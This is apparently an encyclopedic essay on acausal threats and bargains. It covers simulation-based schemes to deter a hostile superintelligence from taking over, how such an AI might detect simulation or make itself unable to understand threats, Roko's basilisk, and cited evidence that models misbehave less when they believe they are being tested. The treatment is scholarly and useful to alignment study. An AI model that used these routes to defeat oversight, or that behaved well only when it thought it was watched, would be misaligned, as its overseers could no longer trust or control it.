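Even if the survivors would run the simulations, the hostile AI might ignore them. Some AI designs cannot represent a computer as powerful as themselves, so they could not conceive of most of these simulations. An AI might have a policy of ignoring or retaliating against coercion, or it might think that simulators who want something else are more likely. The reward might also be worth less to it than what it would have to give up. Nelson remarked that humans never change their behaviour because of simulation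 arguments, and that the reason might apply to many other intelligences, or even all of them.

Lastly, the promise might make no difference. The survivors might break it, or a friendly AI might run the simulations even if no one had promised to.

### Matolcsi's version

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) develops the trade in more detail. Matolcsi assumes that humanity builds a superintelligence aligned with its goals, settles a large part of the universe, and then simulates many societies that are about to build a superintelligence. If the AI in a simulation takes over, the simulators watch what it does.

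An AI that passes the test gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails can expect at best a server to run on. To pass, the AI must stop other dangerous AIs from being built and otherwise leave people alone. It must then change its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to make this change before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, and trying to find out early counts as a failure.

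Matolcsi gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it spares the Earth, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is a simulated copy. By his figures, it should comply if it is more than 1/11 likely to be a copy. A real AI would also remain bound by its altered code even after working out that nobody was simulating it.

He insists that the simulators should not torture an AI that refuses, and wants every simulated AI to be better off for having existed. His reasons are mainly moral, but he also wants to avoid making what a decision theorist would count as a threat.

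### Soares's objections

Matolcsi was replying to Nate Soares, who co-developed functional decision theory and had argued that an AI's decision theory will not make it treat humans well. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, cooperates only if doing so gets it more paperclips. Soares considered a plan in which humans ask for half the universe and later use some of it to reward simulated copies of the AI. The AI would get one universe's worth of paperclips by taking everything, but only 0.51 if it handed over half and the humans used 1% of the universe for its reward. Matolcsi agrees that this plan fails. In his own proposal, the reward comes from worlds where humans won by other means.

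Soares also saw no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans, since they might just as well reward an AI for being very good at achieving its own goals. Matolcsi answers that Earth's descendants have the most reason to simulate Earth at this moment, and that friendly descendants have at least as much reason to do so as hostile ones.

In the discussion that followed, Soares said the argument does not depend on the simulations. An AI that cares about total paperclips will consider how many it can gain across all the worlds where agents like it exist. A million copies that earn ten planets each are worth the same to it as one copy that earns ten million planets. Matolcsi accepted this for an AI that maximises expected value, but thought the first AI to take over might reason more like a human and be swayed more by a high chance of being a copy.

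If humans succeed in a fraction q of worlds, they must give the AI more than (1 − q)/q planets in those worlds for each planet the AI gives up in the worlds where they fail. This threshold is 9 planets at a 10% success rate and 99 at 1%.

Much of the exchange was about how small q might be. Soares used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch of reality. Someone can be 20% confident that humanity will succeed without thinking that it succeeds in 20% of branches, just as someone can be unsure of the answer to a sum even though it is the same in every branch. If success required 75 coincidences, each with even odds, humanity would survive in only about one branch in 40 billion trillion. Even by trading everything they had, the survivors would struggle to obtain a single star for the branches that failed.

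Another participant replied that success can't be that rare if efforts to prevent a disaster are worthwhile. Tiny chance events affect who is born. If one such event can produce a person whose work lowers the risk by one in ten billion, the fraction of branches that survive must be far larger than Soares's figure. Soares agreed that this was likely if one counts branches that split off 50 years ago. But he thought the people in those branches would feel less attached to this population and have many other lost populations to rescue.

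How much the survivors must offer the AI also depends on whether sparing humans would delay its expansion. An AI that can't tear up the Earth for raw materials might start expanding later, and some galaxies would meanwhile move out of reach or be taken by other civilisations. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable resources. At a 1% success rate, the survivors could make up for this with about a millionth of what they own. At a rate of one in a billion, they would need ten times everything they own.

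Soares conceded part of the argument after a private discussion prompted by a proposed bet. He had thought that simulators would waste most of their effort on AIs that had never existed, but he now accepted that they could watch for real species about to launch a hostile AI and make their offer to that AI. He still thought this amounted to aliens buying humans from the AI that had defeated them, and that what the aliens then did would more likely be strange than pleasant. But he accepted that a non-negligible share of the aliens would be keeping their side of a bargain.

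### Who pays, and whether they would

The survivors give up resources after the danger has passed. Nothing they do then can save the people in another branch, so a causal decision theorist among them would see no reason to do it. They are in the same position as Gauthier's farmer after his own harvest is in.

Matolcsi admits that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, because it gives up ten planets to save one. He would make it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. He worries that this feeling will fade once everyone is safe, and describes his promise as his present self yelling at his future self not to back out.

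One commenter doubted that such a promise could bind anyone, and compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi answered that an adult probably would keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth on toys. The commenter replied that this fraction would matter much more to future utilitarians, who could always find a use for more resources. Someone else argued that the AI doesn't need certainty, because an offer of ten planets for one could still be worth taking even if it thought the survivors were only 50% likely to keep the promise.

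In his "Open Promise" of November 2007, Nelson tried to make the promise small enough for people to keep. They commit themselves without knowing what they will have to do. After a good outcome, an advanced AI looks for the promise that would have been most useful to have made. The people who committed themselves then carry it out, as long as it takes no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources and requires nothing they consider blatantly unethical. A hostile AI would have to work out what that promise was.

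Correlated choice gives the survivors another possible reason to give up resources. People who decide now that they would do so have some evidence that similar people elsewhere will do the same for them. Matolcsi believes this makes them partly responsible for their own rescue. Soares compared this to a child claiming some credit for a fireman's rescue because he would have done the same if he were bigger.

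### Goals that a simulator can satisfy

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this kind of influence "anthropic capture". As *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) describes it, an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals may behave in ways it expects its simulators to reward if it thinks there is a substantial chance that it is in a simulation.

The goals need to be modest because the AI could gain so much by ignoring the simulator if it were real. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an AI with insatiable goals might believe it is probably simulated and still ignore the simulators. Suppose it could gain a billion units by taking over the real world or a thousand by pleasing a simulator, but couldn't do both. It would comply only if it put the chance that it was real below about one in a million. Matolcsi's offer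 avoids this problem by asking for one planet and leaving the AI the rest of the universe.

A simulated reward is also worthless to an AI that wants real paperclips, so the simulators have to deliver the reward outside the simulation. They can demand more from an AI that wants only to survive. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals, give it a 50% chance of survival if it merely spared the humans, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed them. A real AI with this goal would give up very little by complying, since it doesn't need the whole universe to survive.

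Simulators' moral limits could help an AI tell whether it is being simulated. Matolcsi would not create an AI that would be miserable whatever happened. A hostile AI that found its existence miserable could therefore conclude that no one like him was simulating it, and kill everyone. He accepts this weakness in the plan because he thinks fixing it would be wrong.

The AI might also look for other evidence. Soares expects a superintelligence to recognise the real world, for example by the amount of computing power available there. It could test this with problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Matolcsi doubts that a young AI could rule out simulators with the resources of many galaxies, especially if they could alter its senses and even its thinking. But *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* notes that an AI that isn't persuaded at the start may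 gradually come to believe there is no simulator if none ever seems to intervene.

### Competing simulators

Elga's brain race is a contest between simulators with opposite demands. The payoffs in the LessWrong example can be extended to show the effect. Suppose a second simulator reverses the incentives, so that its copies get 10 for defecting and −100 for complying. Let r be the chance that the agent is real, h the chance that it is in the first simulator's hands, and k the chance that it is in the second's. Complying is then better if

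h > k + 6r/11.

If the two simulators are equally likely, their effects cancel out, and the agent defects as if it were certain it was real. If the second is more likely, the agent has another reason to defect.

One of Matolcsi's commenters argued that the hostile AI could be the simulator itself. After taking over, it could use few resources to run simulations in which a young AI loses nothing by ignoring the humans. If hostile AIs win far more often than humans do, they can produce these copies with far fewer resources per world. Matolcsi replied that most of the resources go to the reward, not the simulation. Some humans would give up many planets to save the Earth, but an AI that values every planet equally would not give up more than one planet to gain one. The commenter doubted that the two sides would compete to run more simulations. If the AI was very likely to win from the start,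 he expected humans to get a correspondingly small share of any bargain, however many simulations either side ran.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers an AI trained only to make predictions. A future hostile superintelligence could run many simulations of this predictor and control what happened in them. If the predictor thought it was probably in one of these simulations, it would predict whatever the superintelligence had arranged, even when it was answering questions in the real world. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a threat closer to the one against Dr. Evil. One AI threatens to simulate millions of copies of another in its present situation and punish those that don't obey. The second AI may be working faithfully for humans, so being willing to obey possible simulators could make it less safe.

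If there are many possible simulators, the agent also has to guess what they want. Nelson thought other simulation arguments might completely outweigh his own. Matolcsi thinks it unlikely that many other candidates for who runs the simulation will be as plausible as a successful humanity. According to Habdank, the economist Robin Hanson took a very different view of what simulators might reward, arguing that people who suspect they are simulated have some reason to enjoy the present, make themselves amusing to watch and worry less about others.

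Habdank proposes to remove the ambiguity by giving an AI a definite account of its simulator, which he calls Simulation Theology. In this account, an optimiser outside our universe runs the universe as a simulation to train a network on human lives, as engineers train robots in simulated worlds. If humanity died out or became uniform, the simulation would lose its purpose, and the optimiser would probably end it, and the AI with it. The optimiser also sees everything, so the AI could never defect unobserved. Habdank presents the account as a hypothesis to test and says he chose its tenets for their effect on behaviour. An AI that knew why the tenets were chosen would have little reason to think they were true.

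There is some evidence that similar beliefs affect how current AI models behave. Habdank cites stress tests of 16 models, in which Anthropic's model Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested than when it stated that the situation was real. In other experiments, models' awareness of being evaluated reduced their covert actions. But it is much easier for a model to suspect a test than to believe in an unseen simulator, because it has met many tests and knows roughly what its testers want. Habdank also warns that a model that behaves well only because it thinks it is being watched will stop when it no longer thinks so. He proposes experiments to test whether also giving the model a purpose and a stake in humanity's survival would make its good behaviour more robust.

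## Threats that fail because one side does not observe the other

A simulator can threaten only an agent that considers whether it is being simulated. More generally, threats at a distance can fail because one side lacks knowledge about the other. The target may not model the threatener at all, the threatener may be unable to tell what the target did, or the target may never be able to learn whether the threatener carried out the harm. Agents in contact can often get this knowledge by watching each other, but isolated agents can get it only by prediction.

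### When the target does not model the threatener

Schelling observed that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home. In *Arms and Influence*, he argued more broadly that a threat can't work on someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself, and that the threatener probably won't bother to make it. Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026) reproduces the passage.

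People sometimes arrange to be unreachable. Schelling remarks in *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* that a firm that hires a collecting agency can no longer hear its debtors' pleas or threats. He also describes officials who have authority to negotiate only the tariffs on cheese and cars, so nobody can pressure them by threatening to raise a third tariff.

Being unreachable protects a target only if this is true before the threatener commits itself. Schelling thought that genuine ignorance might protect a target better than pretended ignorance, because it is more convincing. But if the threatener doesn't notice the ignorance and commits itself anyway, both sides lose.

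In the threat game described earlier, the device shows a demand to its model of the target. Suppose the real target has never considered that such a device might exist. The model may give in, but the target has received no demand and keeps its resources. The threatener has spent 1 on the device and gained nothing.

A threatener that isn't sure whether the target has worked out its demand may still make the threat. With the earlier figures, it gains 9 if the target has worked out the demand and yields, and loses 1 if the target hasn't worked it out. If u is the chance that the target hasn't, the threat's expected value is 9(1 − u) − u, or 9 − 10u, so the threat is worth making if u is below 90%.

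An unaware target can also be worse off than one that knows about the threat. If the device's model of the target has only the target's information, the model won't comply, and the device will do the harm. The target then loses 20 because of a demand it never heard. Ignorance therefore protects the target reliably only if the threatener knows that the target is unaware.

### Making oneself unable to understand threats

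An agent might therefore want to make itself ignorant where a threatener will see it do so. A participant in a LessWrong discussion raised this as an objection to Nelson's plan to deter a hostile AI with promised simulations. Before it first looks at the outside world, the AI could rewrite itself so that it can't understand such threats. Anyone simulating the AI would see it do this before they could threaten it. The AI would then commit first in the humans' simulation, an advantage that the humans were supposed to have under Nelson's plan.

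Another participant worked out when this would pay. The AI in the example wants to complete a calculation, and it is more likely to succeed if it turns the Earth into computing hardware. Three probabilities matter:

- Pb is its chance of success if it ignores threats and uses the Earth.
- Pg is its chance of success if it complies and leaves the Earth alone.
- Pn is the chance that it is not being simulated.

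If the AI blinds itself and is real, it succeeds with probability Pb. If it blinds itself and is in a simulation, it fails the simulators' test and they stop it, so its chance of success is zero. Its overall chance is Pb × Pn. If it keeps its ability to understand the threat and complies, its chance is Pg either way. Blindness therefore pays only if

Pb × Pn > Pg.

Suppose Pb is 0.99 and Pg is 0.90. If Pn is 0.95, blindness gives the AI a 94% chance of success, which is better than the 90% it gets by complying. If Pn is 0.90, blindness gives 89%, so the AI should comply. The threshold for Pn is about 0.91. This threshold rises when the simulators ask for less, because the AI then gives up less by complying. If Pg were 0.98, the AI would have to be about 99% sure that it was real. It couldn't become surer by looking around, since a perfect simulation would look the same as reality.

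This calculation assumes that the simulators stop every AI that doesn't comply, including the blind ones. If they do, blindness is no better than understanding the threat and ignoring it, because both succeed with probability Pb × Pn. But the original objection was that simulators would give up on seeing that an AI had blinded itself. If they don't simulate blind AIs, a blind AI must be real, and its chance of success is 0.99 however many simulations they would otherwise have run.

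Whether blindness benefits the AI therefore depends largely on how the simulators respond to it. One reply to the objection was that they could commit to carrying out the threat even if they expected the AI to blind itself. An AI that foresaw this might leave its understanding intact. If x is the chance that the simulators have this policy, a blind AI succeeds with probability Pb × (1 − x(1 − Pn)). With the figures above and a Pn of 0.90, blindness benefits the AI if x is below about 91%. If simulations are so numerous that Pn is 0.50, x must be below about 18%.

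Simulators gain nothing from punishing an AI that is already blind. They would adopt a policy of doing so only to influence AIs that have yet to decide whether to be blind. This is therefore another contest over who will refuse to adjust, like the one between a committed threatener and a committed refuser.

How the AI became blind also matters. To choose blindness, it must first understand the kind of threat it wants to avoid, and at that point the prospect of punishment for blinding itself can still sway it. An AI that was never able to take simulators seriously can't be swayed this way. Nelson published a list of several such AIs shortly before *Adam Elga on deterrence*. Makers who believe their own world is real might build that belief into the AI as an axiom. An AI that evolved might acquire the same axiom because it was useful.

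Nelson considered these AIs irrational in one respect. He thought AIs in that position would do better on average if they accepted that they might be simulated. By the inequality, this is true only when Pb × Pn is less than Pg. Otherwise the axiom, although unjustified, helps the AI get what it wants.

Another reply to the objection was that deterrence is certain to fail only if every AI makes itself ignore threats from everyone and every simulation of this kind counts as a threat. An AI that made itself ignore only threats could still accept the later version of Nelson's proposal, in which the simulators offer a trade.

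### When the threatener cannot tell what the target did

Schelling uses the compulsory secret ballot as an example of a threatener being unable to see what someone does. Secrecy protects voters from coercion, though it also makes their votes harder to sell. People who can't observe an individual's act sometimes respond to a result instead. A briber may pay only if his candidate wins, and an employer may punish the whole staff for one person's theft. This weakens the individual's incentive because one person may have little effect on the result. For example, a single vote rarely decides an election.

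An isolated threatener can't observe even a collective result. The target has no reason to yield if the threatener always does the harm or never does it, so the threatener has to rely on a good prediction of whether the target yields.

Suppose the device's model matches the target's real choice with probability m, whether the target yields or refuses. In the threat game, a target that yields loses 10, plus another 20 if the model wrongly predicts refusal, so its average loss is 10 + 20(1 − m). A target that refuses loses 20m on average. Yielding is better only if m is above 75%.

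| Accuracy of the model | Average loss from yielding | Average loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 70% | 16 | 14 |
| 75% | 15 | 15 |
| 90% | 12 | 18 |

At 70% accuracy, the threatener predicts far better than chance, but the target should still refuse. It needs no commitment to refusing here, because yielding doesn't reduce its risk of harm enough. As in Mechanical Blackmail, a worse threat can work with less accurate prediction. If the harm to the target were 100 instead of 20, any accuracy above 55% would be enough to make it yield.

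These figures apply only to a target that counts the link between its own choice and the model's.

### Harm that the target can never learn about

Suppose the threatener makes the decision itself instead of building an automatic device. It has correctly predicted that the target refused, and it must decide whether to do the harm.

A threatener in contact with others often has a reason to carry out its threat, because doing so protects its reputation. Schelling pointed out that staking one's reputation requires publicity and doesn't work if nobody can observe the outcome. He also suggested dividing a large threat into a series of small ones, so that the target learns from the first few that the rest are serious. Neither method is available to an isolated threatener, because the target will never find out what the threatener did.

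A CDT threatener has no reason to carry out its threat, because the target has already made its choice and nothing the threatener does can change it. In the threat game, doing the harm lowers the threatener's payoff by 2 and brings it no benefit, so it refrains, and a target that knows this has nothing to fear. A threatener that wants to do the harm for its own sake is an exception, but yielding may not stop such an agent.

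A policy-based threatener instead compares a policy of doing the harm with a policy of doing nothing. Let y be the probability that the target yields if the threatener's policy is to carry out the harm, and z the probability that it yields if the policy is to do nothing. If the gain from a target that yields is g and the cost of the harm to the threatener is e, then carrying out the harm is worth

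g(y − z) − e(1 − y)

more than doing nothing.

Suppose g is 10 and e is 2, as before, and 20% of targets would yield even to a threatener that never followed through. If 60% yield to one that does, following through is worth 3.2 more on average. The two policies break even when y is one third. But if the target can't tell them apart, y and z are both 20%, and following through just leaves the threatener 1.6 worse off on average.

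A policy-based threatener can have a reason to carry out a threat even if the target never observes the harm, but only if the target's choice depends on what the threatener would really do. The target's belief in the threat is not enough, because if a bluff would frighten the target just as much, the threatener should bluff.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known threat of this kind comes from a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in July 2010. According to the forum's reference page, *Roko's basilisk*, it is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument was supposed to put people in danger.

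Roko was writing about a powerful AI that would pursue what humanity would ideally want. Yudkowsky's name for this goal was "coherent extrapolated volition". Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible, because it could then prevent more suffering and disaster. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who had known about the risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. His argument can be set out in four steps:

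1. At some point, people will build an AI that would have preferred them to do more to bring it about.
2. Some people alive before then can work out how the AI will make decisions, including its policy of punishing those who knew and did not help.
3. To avoid the punishment, these people give more than they otherwise would.
4. Once it exists, the AI finds out who did not help and punishes them, because it would not have had this influence without the policy.

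Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, since they had a better chance of simulating its reasoning. He concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, and he was not urging anyone to donate. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, many later accounts reversed his conclusion. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring out a mob with pitchforks against the AI's developers, Roko replied that he sided with the mob. Most LessWrong users rejected the argument, both as a reason to build the AI and as a reason not to.

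The people's actions affect whether and when the AI exists, so the two are not fully isolated. But the AI can't affect what the people did before it existed, which means its threat has to work without causally influencing them.

*Roko's basilisk* gives a simplified version with an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob, who know each other's source code. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice can read this in his code before he exists, so she seems to have a reason to pay. But if Bob follows CDT, she can see that he won't waste resources on rewarding or punishing a past choice. If he follows a policy-based theory, he may treat Alice's accurate model of him as a copy of himself and see her decision as linked to his.

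The argument fails at its second step if the target doesn't model the threatener. The AI can't have influenced people who never thought about it, so it gains nothing by punishing them. The same is true of people who have heard of the AI but can't work out what it would do. People today are in this position because, unlike Alice, who has Bob's code, they have only a vague idea of a machine that nobody has designed.

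The AI's ignorance of what people did could block the first half of the fourth step, but this is the weakest of the obstacles. An AI that arises on Earth could check donation records, and might search old online discussions for people who understood the argument and defied it. It would have more trouble finding those who thought about it in private. An AI in a region that people can never affect would have no records and would have to rely on predictions.

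The rest of the fourth step runs into the problem of unobserved harm. By the time the AI decides whether to punish people, they have already helped or failed to help. Some of them might still be alive, but punishing them would not change what they did. An AI that follows CDT therefore has no reason to punish anyone. A policy-based AI has a reason only if people's earlier choices depended on whether it would follow through.

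Yudkowsky tried to protect people by keeping them ignorant. In an angry reply to Roko, he told readers not to think about superintelligences blackmailing them in enough detail to give the superintelligences a motive. He then deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years. The ban attracted attention, other websites spread the story, and many readers concluded that LessWrong users believed the argument. He later wrote that he had never thought Roko's original scenario was right, but had worried that some variant of it might be dangerous.

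### Whether such threats can work on humans

In a 2014 statement, Yudkowsky said that, as he understood it, nobody on Earth knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. If an AI could influence people through their predictions of it, it would most like to have them believe its threat and then use no resources carrying it out. This is like defecting in a prisoner's dilemma against someone who expects cooperation. To rule out such a bluff, the target would need very strong knowledge of the AI. Two AIs determined to cooperate might work to acquire such knowledge about each other, but a target has no reason to do so just to make a blackmailer's threat credible.

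Raemon's *Worrying less about acausal extortion* adds that simulating an AI well enough to make a specific, conditional deal with it would take an enormous brain, perhaps the size of a planet. A human who vaguely imagines a future AI isn't doing this. Raemon also argues that worrying is pointless, because thinking about these threats wastes time if they don't work and probably makes a person more vulnerable if they do. This second argument is weaker for someone who could use the time to settle on a policy of refusal, although they can do that without studying any particular threatener.

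One reader of Raemon's post asked why the AI would need people to know so much about it, since torture might be worthwhile if it made them even slightly more likely to help. But by the formula above, that depends on the difference between y and z, which is how much more likely people are to help an AI that would punish them than one that wouldn't. People who can't tell these AIs apart will respond to both in the same way, however frightened they are.

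The April 2026 post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* disputes the consensus. It considers any AI whose goals depend on its own existence, dropping Roko's assumption that the AI shares human values. It notes that many people remain deeply disturbed by the idea despite the arguments against it, and that some of them may act on their fear. That would show that the idea can influence people, but not that their behaviour depends on what an actual AI will do. Without that dependence, the AI would have no reason to punish them.

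The post also answers the objection that punishment wastes resources. The AI could punish in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of possible worlds. This would use fewer resources, but it would also reduce the expected harm to each target. If the threatener in the threat game did the harm only 1% of the time, a target who refused would lose 0.2 on average instead of 20. Since a target who yields loses 10, the harm would have to be more than 50 times as bad to make yielding worthwhile.

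Another dispute is about whether an AI would reason this way. A commenter called Tailcalled argued that an AI that starts with CDT might change itself to make deals without causal contact, but only deals that begin after the change, so it would see no benefit in threatening people in its past. The post replies with Newcomb's problem, where a decision process can be linked to an earlier prediction. This explains why a policy-based AI might care about the past, but it gives an AI that reasons causally no reason to start doing so.

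A commenter called Interstice had raised a different difficulty, which is that many AIs might arise from human civilisation and some could threaten anyone who obeyed the others. Nobody could then make an informed decision to comply with one of them. The post's reason for doubting this is that agents that can influence each other without contact should also be able to coordinate. But that doesn't show they would coordinate on threatening humans, and they might agree to leave humans alone.

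The post notes that deliberate ignorance has a limit, because someone who has already thought hard about a threat may not be able to forget what they understood. Schelling's advice to be unavailable before the threat arrives comes too late for such a person, who has to rely on refusal or on the threatener's lack of a motive.

Even if this argument holds for humans, it may not hold for advanced AIs. Another of Raemon's readers agreed that these threats probably don't work between humans and AIs, but worried that future AIs, whether or not they shared human goals, might be able to model distant agents in detail that humans can't.

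### What ignorance costs

An agent that doesn't model distant agents can't cooperate with them either. In the earlier example of two civilisations, one that never considers the other stays at 10 instead of reaching about 14.1.

Suppose a civilisation that models others gains 4.1 from each trading partner and loses 10 to each threatener, because it yields to threats. It would then do better not to model others only if there were more than 41 threateners for every 100 trading partners. If it refuses threats and most threateners foresee this, it loses less to each threatener on average, so there would have to be even more threateners for ignorance to be better.

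In his reply to Roko, Yudkowsky wanted to keep the benefits of cooperation. He thought the obvious policy was to accept every mutually beneficial trade and ignore every attempt at blackmail. He would leave the trading to a friendly AI that understood the subject better. On that view, humans can stay ignorant for now and lose only the trades that can't wait.

In an essay that Raemon quotes, Critch suggests that much cooperation may not require detailed knowledge of any particular agent. He argues that distant civilisations would do better to work out what many others value than to simulate one trading partner at a time. If a civilisation produced something that many others wanted, they might all reward it at once. Civilisations could also support general norms, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch thinks moral philosophers already do something similar when they ask what reflective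 beings could all accept.

An agent that reasoned only at this level might benefit from widely shared norms while knowing too little about any single threatener to give it a motive to make threats. Raemon regards the question as unsettled, and *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* raises the possibility that such norms would protect only minds able to take part in this reasoning, which might exclude humans. Some bargains also require more than general knowledge. To agree on a 60–40 division of resources, for example, each civilisation has to know what the other wants and which offers it would reject, and that may be enough to understand the other's threats.

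## How knowledge can be shared without messages, and how much of it is needed

For isolated agents to influence each other in most of the ways described so far, each must know something about how the other reasons. Some of these ways also require each agent to know what the other knows. Because isolated agents can't talk, they have to get this knowledge from something they already have in common.

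### Where shared knowledge can come from

One way agents can share knowledge without messages is by being in the same situation. If two copies of an agent read the same note in sealed rooms, each can tell what the other is thinking from its own thoughts. They may not need the same past. Armstrong adopts the principle that identical agents will decide alike if they face identical choices with the same consequences and probabilities, however they came to face them. But an agent can't tell from this symmetry whether it has a counterpart. In one case he discusses, a coin toss determines whether one or two copies of an agent are created, in separate, identical rooms. Each copy can be fairly sure that any other copy would choose as it does, but not that another copy exists.

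Shared knowledge could also come from source code. An agent with a copy of the other's code can in principle work out what the other will believe, including about the first agent. The programs in a program game receive each other's code, but isolated agents have to infer it.

Agents can also share knowledge by reasoning from the same premises. Arithmetic is the same everywhere, so two civilisations that have never met may both know the theorems of game theory and expect any advanced civilisation to know them. In the standard models of knowledge, agents know everything that follows from what they know, so whatever follows from common knowledge is also common knowledge, without any message. Real agents may miss some of these consequences.

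Shared premises may still leave several options open. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that each agent expects the other to choose because it stands out. If two strangers win a prize only by naming the same whole number, both might say 1. For the two civilisations with 100 units of resources each, an even split stands out too. If instead one has 300 units and the other 100, splitting the resources of both regions evenly would give each about 19.3, but the richer civilisation would gain only 2.0 over being selfish, while the poorer would gain 9.3. Dividing the gains equally is then just as natural a choice, and neither civilisation can ask which of the two the other would choose.

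### Norms that distant agents could each work out

In *Acausal normalcy*, the essay that Raemon quotes, Critch (2023) considers norms that many civilisations might reach separately. Reaching them looks circular, because each civilisation has to reason about what the others will conclude from reasoning about it. Agents that simulated each other to do this would start simulations within simulations. Critch points out that a written argument can avoid this regress, and recommends Payor's lemma, a result in logic.

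Let x be the statement that all the agents support a certain norm. Suppose they follow this rule: they support the norm if there is a proof that x would be true if x were provable. The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose x is provable. Then the weaker statement "if x is provable, x is true" is also provable.
2. By the rule, the agents support the norm, so x is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 amount to a proof of "if x is provable, x is true".
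4. By the rule again, the agents support the norm.

This argument is simpler than the proof that two FairBots cooperate, because it doesn't need a specially constructed sentence. But it applies only to agents that follow the rule, and it would work equally well for a bad norm if those agents applied the rule to it.

Critch uses focal points to explain which norms agents would consider. He thinks what is common among civilisations helps to determine what they agree is right, and vice versa. His main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as skin, fences and national borders. "Get my consent before entering my home" is a better candidate than a rule about following fashion, because a boundary exists whatever anyone thinks of it, which makes it easy to imagine others considering the same norm. On a larger scale, one civilisation might need another's consent before filling the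 other's region with copies of itself.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked why civilisations wouldn't instead work out their own values and merge them into a single goal. He added that most of the participants might be AIs whose makers had failed to give them the intended goals. Critch answered that merging also requires norms, because the civilisations would have to decide whether to add or multiply their utilities, and one that had exaggerated its preferences could exploit the others. This is a good reason to think they would need some rules before merging, but distant agents might still choose different ones.

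Another commenter expected the most expansionist civilisations to control most of the resources. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *acausal normalcy*, someone asked who would count as a participant and suggested that correlations with agents who defect out of ignorance might rule out some norms. Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey the norms he describes.

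### Why messages do not produce common knowledge

Being able to talk helps agents less than it might seem, because ordinary messages do not create common knowledge, as Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed in 1990. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, explain the result with a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive, so the receiver doesn't know when the sender sent it.

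Two seconds after sending the message, the sender knows that the receiver has it. But the receiver may have got it only at that moment. If so, the receiver must consider it possible that the sender sent it just one second ago and isn't yet sure that it has arrived. After another second the sender can rule this out, but the receiver may not yet know that the sender has done so. Each further level of knowledge takes more time, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so it is never reached.

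The reason is that when a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so it would have to become common knowledge for everyone at the same instant. Even a millisecond's uncertainty about clocks or delivery times prevents this. Messages that can get lost cause a similar problem, because whoever sent the last one can't know that it arrived. By this standard, two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal don't have common knowledge of it.

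Gonczarowski and Moses think the fault lies in the definition of common knowledge, and they propose one that refers to events instead of instants. Suppose a pigeon carries a note to another city in seven or eight hours and always arrives. When the sender releases the pigeon, she knows that the receiver will know the note's contents when he reads it. When he reads it, he knows that she knew this when she released the pigeon, and so on without end. Under their definition, the note's contents are common knowledge between the sender when she releases the pigeon and the receiver when he reads the note. This requires that neither event ever happens without the other happening at some time. The new definition agrees with the old one when knowledge doesn't change over time. It doesn't help with messages that can get lost, because the sender might then send a note that nobody reads.

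The new definition suits isolated agents. Two civilisations might derive the same conclusion from the same premises a billion years apart. If both are certain to do so at some time, each can know, when it reaches the conclusion, that the other will know the same on reaching it. Even on the old definition, agents whose premises are common knowledge from the start don't have to create new common knowledge.

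Isolated agents can't be sure that they share the same premises. A distant civilisation may never have studied game theory, or may have settled on a different decision theory. Because the agents exchange no messages, none can be lost, but they also can't ask each other which premises they hold.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed that a small doubt can have a large effect even when players know a great deal about each other's knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives an example in which two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. Conditions are normal with probability 51%, and then each player gets 2 if both choose A. Otherwise conditions are special, and each gets 2 if both choose B but nothing if both choose A. In either case, a player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 4, and the other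 gets nothing.

Only Lizzi learns what the conditions are. If they are special, her computer emails Joanna's, which automatically sends a confirmation. Lizzi's computer then confirms receipt of that confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. If each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, 99 messages get through on average. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent and then makes her choice.

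The result follows step by step:

1. If conditions are normal, Lizzi chooses A.
2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either conditions are normal or Lizzi's first message got lost. The probabilities are 0.51 and 0.0049, so Joanna is 99% sure that conditions are normal, and she chooses A.
3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either the message got lost (a 1% chance) or it arrived and the reply got lost (a 0.99% chance). Lizzi should therefore be 50.25% sure that Joanna has received nothing and will choose A. Choosing B is worth at most 2 × 0.4975 − 4 × 0.5025, or about −1.02, so she chooses A, which is worth 0.
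4. If Joanna's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, she has the same doubt about Lizzi, so she chooses A too. The argument then repeats for every number of messages.

Both players always choose A, even if 50 messages get through, so that both know that conditions are special, both know that both know, and so on for many levels. If the special conditions were common knowledge, both could safely choose B. According to *Faulty Communication*, a lack of common knowledge can still make coordination impossible when the timing of messages is more realistic or there are more than two players.

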